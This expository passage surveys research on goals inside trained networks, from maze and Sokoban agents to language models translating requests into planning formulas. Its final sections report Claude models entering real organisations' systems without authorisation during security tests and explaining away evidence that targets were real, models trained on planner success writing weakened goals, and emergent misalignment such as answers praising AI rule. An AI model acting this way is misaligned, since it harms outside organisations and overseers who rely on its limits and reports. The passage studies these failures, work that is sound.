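The simplest remedy for a network known to have the wrong goal is to train it on the right one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how completely this replaces the old goal. They trained 12 maze agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. They tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

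The agent often remained attracted to features of the first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the color red, the agent became more attracted to it and learned less about the new goal's other feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences. In STRIPS, the order of earlier goals doesn't matter because the planner uses only the current goal.

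The preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the rest. Brown and Young could also predict many preferences from an agent's training history with a model that had only a few parameters.

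These agents generalized more by shape than by color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So we can't assume that a network will learn the feature a person would consider most important.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

Brown and Young described goals through behavior, while other researchers have looked inside networks. The clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network they studied, called a DRC, receives a picture of the level and has a memory that it updates several times before each move. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a search procedure.

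Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a plan in the memory of an agent that pushes boxes onto targets. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a label from these numbers. One label was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or "never" if it would not. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted plans became more accurate.

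Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each label, and adding the weights for "right" to the network's numbers for a square makes the network represent a push to the right there. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then marked the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the correct direction. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares edits made with trained probes to edits made with random ones.

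| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way: trained probe | Random probe | Agent pushes a box the long way: trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So researchers can change the plan while the network's ability to carry it out stays intact.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a DRC makes such a plan. The memory they studied has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. Many channels represent movement in a single direction, so the researchers could read the plan without probes. They identified 59 channels that hold the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by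 10.5%.

The planning works roughly like this:

1. The network marks the first few squares of possible routes, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
2. Small patterns of weights extend each route one square at a time, and turn it if it can't continue straight on.
3. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

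Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by forcing the values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They also strengthened the weights that extend routes, which enabled a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level.

### Is the goal separate from the plan?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The evidence of search is strong because they traced the search to particular weights. It is less clear whether the network has a goal that someone could replace.

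The targets' positions are the part of the goal that is easy to change. The network reads them from the picture and represents them in a few dedicated channels. Moving a target changes where the boxes should go, as it would for a symbolic planner. But pushing boxes onto targets is built into how the network starts its routes at targets and stops them there. Both Sokoban studies made edits that redirected the agent or a box, but neither tested a different type of goal, such as keeping every box off the targets.

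The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, but the values in the network's plan channels don't depend on a route's length. The network prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. This part of the objective is therefore in the timing of the search, and an engineer would not find a representation of "short routes are better" in the network. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

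Editing a maze-solving network gave less general control. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity with and without cheese in a maze. When they subtracted the difference, the network ignored the cheese. The same edit worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so it seems to have hidden cheese at one location rather than removed the network's interest in it. A similar edit for the top right corner made the network more attracted to that corner, and often worked in other mazes. The researchers could also partly steer the network by changing eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position.

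Researchers have found evidence that a chess network looks ahead, but they have not found a separate goal inside it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the search it normally runs with. The network has 15 layers and processes each of the 64 squares separately, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). In complicated positions, its choice of move depends on information about the squares that later moves will use. The 2024 study followed one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several.

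*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) looks at puzzles that the same network "forgets", where an early layer favors the right move but a later one does not. It attributes this to learned priors (general tendencies to favor certain moves) that override the look-ahead. If so, editing only the look-ahead would not fully control the network's play.

An edit can also change an agent's actions without giving it a useful new goal. *ManipScope* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a robot policy's internal representation of the near future with one from a run with a different target. The commanded joint angles changed by about 0.030 radians, but the movement shifted only 0.56 mm toward the other target, and the 95% interval for this shift included zero. Changing the whole instruction shifted the movement by 2.5 mm.

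The most successful goal swap so far was in a language model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking for palindromes in a list of words. They looked for attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text, whose output indicated the next subtask. They then paired prompts that began with the same subtasks but differed in the next one. When the model was about to start that subtask, they made 250 of these heads read the other prompt's task list while the rest of the network read the original. The model wrote code for the other prompt's subtask about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts used different programming languages.

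This is close to what a replaceable goal requires, since the task changed and the ability to write code did not. But the goal was in the prompt rather than in those heads, so a user could have changed it by typing. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model repeatedly reread the task list, compared it with the code written so far and picked what was left. The experiment didn't change whatever makes the model follow task lists. The heads were also somewhat redundant. The model still performed well when the researchers stopped 122 of them from reading the prompt, and failed much more often only when they blocked all 250.

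### The dispute over a "goal slot"

These experiments bear on a debate among AI safety researchers about whether trained networks will have a goal slot, a distinct part that stores the goal and that someone could overwrite.

John Wentworth has proposed a way to change what a trained network searches for. A general search process has to work on many different subproblems, so it needs some representation of its current goal. If training produces such a process, engineers could find that representation and the network's own concept of what people want, then connect the search to that concept. The network would then resemble a symbolic planner, with a goal that people can replace.

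Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope deny that networks have a slot that holds a goal. They see a goal as a convenient summary of how a network behaves, which needn't correspond to any part inside it. They were responding to the argument that advanced AI systems will probably scheme, meaning that they will behave well in training to serve some hidden goal. In one version of this argument, the reason is that far more hidden goals than intended ones would lead to good behavior in training. Belrose and Pope object that this treats training as if it picked a goal at random and put it in a slot. They add that, by similar counting, networks should memorize their training data and fail on anything new, which usually doesn't happen.

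Evan Hubinger replied that they had counted the wrong things. A network can implement a simple solution in many more ways than a complicated one, because the parts of the network that the solution doesn't need can take any form. Counting these implementations therefore favors simple solutions, which explains why networks don't just memorize. Hubinger and Wentworth both argued that the same preference for simplicity could produce general search, since one procedure that works out what to do may be simpler than thousands of separate tricks. Belrose answered that nobody has defined "search" precisely enough to show this, and that a network could search internally without being dangerous.

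Nate Soares expects the first powerful AI systems to be a tangle of mechanisms with no separate slot for a goal, and thinks people misunderstand the worry about alignment when they take it to assume such a slot. On this view, the hard part of alignment is getting a system to pursue any chosen goal reliably. Soares expects a far more capable system to sort out its own tangle eventually, and perhaps to end up with something like a slot, but thinks that by then it would not let people change the goal.

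| Claim | Most relevant evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training can produce internal search (Hubinger, Wentworth) | The Sokoban network builds, rejects and revises routes | Whether a network would learn a search that works for many types of problem |
| Engineers can redirect it (Wentworth) | Edits to the coding model worked 94% of the time; edits to the maze network worked only partly | Whether this works for goals that come from training rather than from a prompt or picture |
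| There is no separate goal to find (Belrose and Pope) | CoinRun's actor and critic learned different goals; the Sokoban preference for short routes is in the search itself | Why some networks nevertheless have separate channels for targets |
| Early systems will be a tangle (Soares) | Retrained maze agents kept old preferences; learned habits overrode look-ahead in chess | Whether more capable systems become tidier |

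The Sokoban results count against the strongest form of Belrose and Pope's skepticism, because they show that a trained network can search internally. They give little support to Wentworth's proposal, which needs a general search with a target that engineers can change. The DRC's search is made of weights that extend box routes. The argument from simplicity also remains untested, because finding search in one network doesn't show that simplicity is why training produced it.

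A more direct test would be to train a network to solve Sokoban levels, then edit only its representation of the goal to give it a different rule for success on the same levels. If it planned as well under the new rule as under the old one, its goal would be replaceable in the same sense as a goal in STRIPS. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have edited the wrong part.

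## Language models given goals in words

A Sokoban network needs editing or retraining to pursue a new kind of goal, but a language model seems to need only a new prompt. The same weights can produce a travel plan or a repaired program, depending on the user's request. The prompt looks like a symbolic planner's separate goal input, but written in English.

People use language models for planning in two main ways. Some have the model translate a request into a goal formula, which a symbolic planner then solves. Others let the model choose the actions itself.

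### From a request to a goal formula

Suppose a user of the three-block planner types, "Build a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom." A typical system handles the request like this:

1. It gives the language model the request, the PDDL domain file and a list of the blocks.
2. The model writes a goal formula. In some systems, it writes the initial state too.
3. A parser checks that the formula is legal PDDL and uses only terms from the domain file.
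4. The planner looks for a plan, and a validator checks that the plan achieves the formula.

The model could write any of these formulas:

| Goal formula | Result of the checks | What the user asked for? |
|---|---|---|
| on(A, B), on(B, C) | three-move plan | yes |
| on(A, B), on(B, C), on(C, table) | three-move plan | yes |
| on(A, B) | two-move plan | no, B stays on the table |
| on(C, B), on(B, A) | three-move plan | no, the tower is upside down |
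| on(A, B), on(B, A) | no plan exists | no |
| under(B, A), under(C, B) | unknown term "under" | no |

The checks catch only the last two mistakes. *LLM+P* (2023), an early paper on this approach, shows a file in which GPT-4 invented a predicate and left out the fact that a block was on the table. A parser would catch the invented predicate, but the missing fact is harder to notice because the planner treats it as false.

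*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of whether a translation means the right thing. Two problems with the same actions are equivalent if, after consistent renaming of objects, they have the same initial state and the same set of successful outcomes. Before comparing two goals, the test adds to each one every fact that must be true whenever that goal is met. It would add on(C, table) to the first formula above, so the first two formulas count as the same goal. A linear planner needed that extra fact to find the shortest plan reliably, so two equally faithful translations can differ in how well they guide a search.

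In 2024, 96.1% of GPT-4o's problem files were legal PDDL and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference files. The models often added object types that the supplied domain file didn't use, probably because other versions of these well-known domains use them. Many errors, like this one, had little to do with misunderstanding the request.

Newer models do much better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave each of three models about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two chances to repair a rejected file.

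| Model | Planner found a valid plan | File equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

Translation is therefore close to solved for small, clearly described problems, although Planetarium's descriptions come from templates and often closely resemble the formulas they describe. The two stronger models also attempted problems that involved durations or quantities and had something to minimize. At least 93% of their files passed every automatic check, but only 7–25% matched the reference. That comparison is strict, so some files that didn't match may still have been reasonable translations.

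At least one file from GPT-4.1-mini was clearly wrong. The request was for a rover to sample soil, send the data and "minimize the recharge counter". The file included the goal of sending the data and set the counter to zero, but left out the instruction to keep it low. A second language model call, meant to catch such omissions, accepted the file. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the second call's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13.

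### Requests that don't fit the language

People also ask for things that the action model can't express. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood collected 90 requests from staff at their company, which uses planners to test video games. People with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of them. A request such as "Reduce the gun's total ammo to zero" is easy to translate, but half of the requests had no correct formula. For example, a planning language without a clock can't express "Eliminate two bots within a 10 seconds time interval".

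Six models from 2025 handled 92–96% of the requests correctly. For the 45 requests that the domain couldn't express, the correct response was to say so, but each model still wrote formulas for two to four of them. This mistake was much more common before Balyo and colleagues added examples to the prompt of why a request might be impossible.

A planning domain can express only some goals, and a language model can hide this familiar limit. If a user asks for a red block in a domain that has no colors, the model may substitute a goal that the domain can express instead of reporting the problem. The user then gets a plan that works but achieves a different goal.

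The choice of formal language matters too. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had models translate tasks with up to 100 steps, where the goal was to finish every step and some steps could happen at the same time. When the models translated the tasks into PDDL2.1, they included about 1% of the required goal facts, and about 5% of the plans were correct. When the same models wrote constraints for a scheduling program, 94% of the plans were correct.

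In a separate set of kitchen tasks, events changed the requirements while a plan was under way. Accuracy with the scheduling program was only 46.1% on these tasks, but a method that updated only the constraints affected by each event raised it to 84.5%. A goal written as a list of constraints can therefore be changed during a run, as long as the system keeps the unaffected constraints as they were.

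### What the planner guarantees

A planner's guarantee applies to the formula it receives. If the formula is on(A, B), the two-move plan is correct and as short as possible, but it doesn't build the tower.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines two properties that a translation can lack. A formula is sound if it accepts only outcomes that the user intends, and complete if it accepts all of them. The formula on(A, B) is complete but unsound, because it accepts the finished tower but also other arrangements. If there were a fourth block, D, a formula that required both the finished tower and D on the table would be sound but incomplete if the user didn't care where D was. No program can fully check either property, because only the user knows which outcomes they intend.

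Unsound formulas are a particular risk when developers train a model on whether the planner succeeds, because weaker goals are easier to achieve. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, tested this with a small language model that wrote both the action model and the problem. Without training, 34.8% of its files were solvable, and 27.1% were solvable and matched the task. After training on planner success alone, 39.8% were solvable, but only 25.6% were solvable and matched the task. Among the solvable files that didn't match, the most common fault was a weakened goal. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic had exploited that program's measure of success in a similar way.

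The full method also trains the model to predict whether the planner will succeed and to repair files that fail. It raised the figures to 70.8% and 66.3%. This training never compared the files with the requests, so it isn't clear why the match between them improved so much.

Another approach is to translate the formula back into plain English. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) describes a system in which one model translates a formal statement without seeing the original request, and another judges whether the translation and the request express the same guarantee. For the weakened blocks goal, the first model might write "A is on B", which would make it obvious that block C is missing.

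Neither good translation nor back-translation helps with requirements the user left out. "Get disk use below 90%" can be translated accurately, and then back into English without changing its meaning, but the planner may still delete the only copy of a manuscript. A language model could probably guess that the user wants to keep the manuscript. But Rosa and colleagues instructed theirs not to add requirements that the description didn't imply, which is sensible if the aim is a faithful translation.

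### When the model chooses the actions

A language model acting as the agent reads the prompt, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result and continues. It has no goal formula and often no separate test of whether it has succeeded.

The prompt states the task and may set some limits. Training determines most of what the prompt leaves open, such as how literally to take the request, which files are too important to delete, and when to ask or give up. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use examples and feedback to change how it responds to requests. These habits apply to every prompt, much as Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules applied to every goal. But a user could read and edit their list of rules, while habits from training are spread through the model's weights. A developer can write standing rules into the prompt, but training still determines how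 reliably the model follows them.

Experiments since 2025 have shown how hard it is to change one of these habits by itself. Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as those praising the idea of AI ruling over people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

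In a control experiment, the users in the training examples explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples didn't show the broader change. So the change depended on the assistant's apparent purpose in the examples, as well as on the code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports and reached misalignment rates of up to 40%. The effect varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

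Training a language model to write insecure code can also change how it responds to a question about boredom. STRIPS didn't have this kind of entanglement. Adding a careless action to a STRIPS domain may lead to bad plans that use it, but the goal and the other actions stay the same.

### Agents that entered real systems

In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Each model was taking a security test in which it had to find a piece of hidden text belonging to a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake. The prompts didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to enter.

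Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models often wrote that their surroundings were simulated. In September, it judged that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has also given the evaluator METR access for an independent investigation.

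The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs after only about 1% of its actions. The fresh copies hadn't seen the statement that there was no internet access, so some of this gap may reflect reasonable trust in the prompt. But trust can't be the whole explanation, because when stronger evidence at one point raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, it went ahead about as often as before.

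Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It usually acknowledged that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic reran parts of both incidents with added information:

| Model | Information added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | Little change in behavior |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that a host was on the public internet | Original plan abandoned; 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
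| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

### Two familiar failures and where they differ

The Opus 4.7 incident resembles the example of the softbot that deletes a manuscript. In both cases, the goal omitted a limit that people would take for granted, and adding the limit largely solved the problem.

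The Mythos 5 incident is closer to the qualification problem. The model's actions would have been harmless only if everything it could reach was simulated, much as McCarthy's river crossing is safe only if the boat doesn't leak.

A program that uses circumscription would drop its assumption on learning of a leak, whereas Mythos 5 mostly explained away evidence against its own. In STRIPS, the goal can't affect whether the planner treats block C as being on block A. Anthropic's findings suggest that the task did influence how Mythos 5 interpreted the facts, although Anthropic's tests of the model's internal activity support this only weakly.

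Limits stated in words, unlike dont-disturb rules, can also lose their effect partway through a task. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points where it had already started on a harmful course, and reminded it to leave alone any system not named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A limit in the original prompt, before the model had started on that course, might have worked better.

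A planner that exhausts its search can report that no plan exists, but the agents had no reliable way to report that a task was impossible. In one incident, an unnamed research model's target shut down partway through the test, and the model went looking for it elsewhere. In reruns where the instructions allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing the target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did try to end its test, but a software fault prevented it.

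Different models can also behave very differently when given the same prompt. In a simulated version of the test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did this only after correctly writing that their environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on real systems. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause in training, but found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning. A new model given an old prompt may therefore follow different unwritten limits while pursuing the same written goal.
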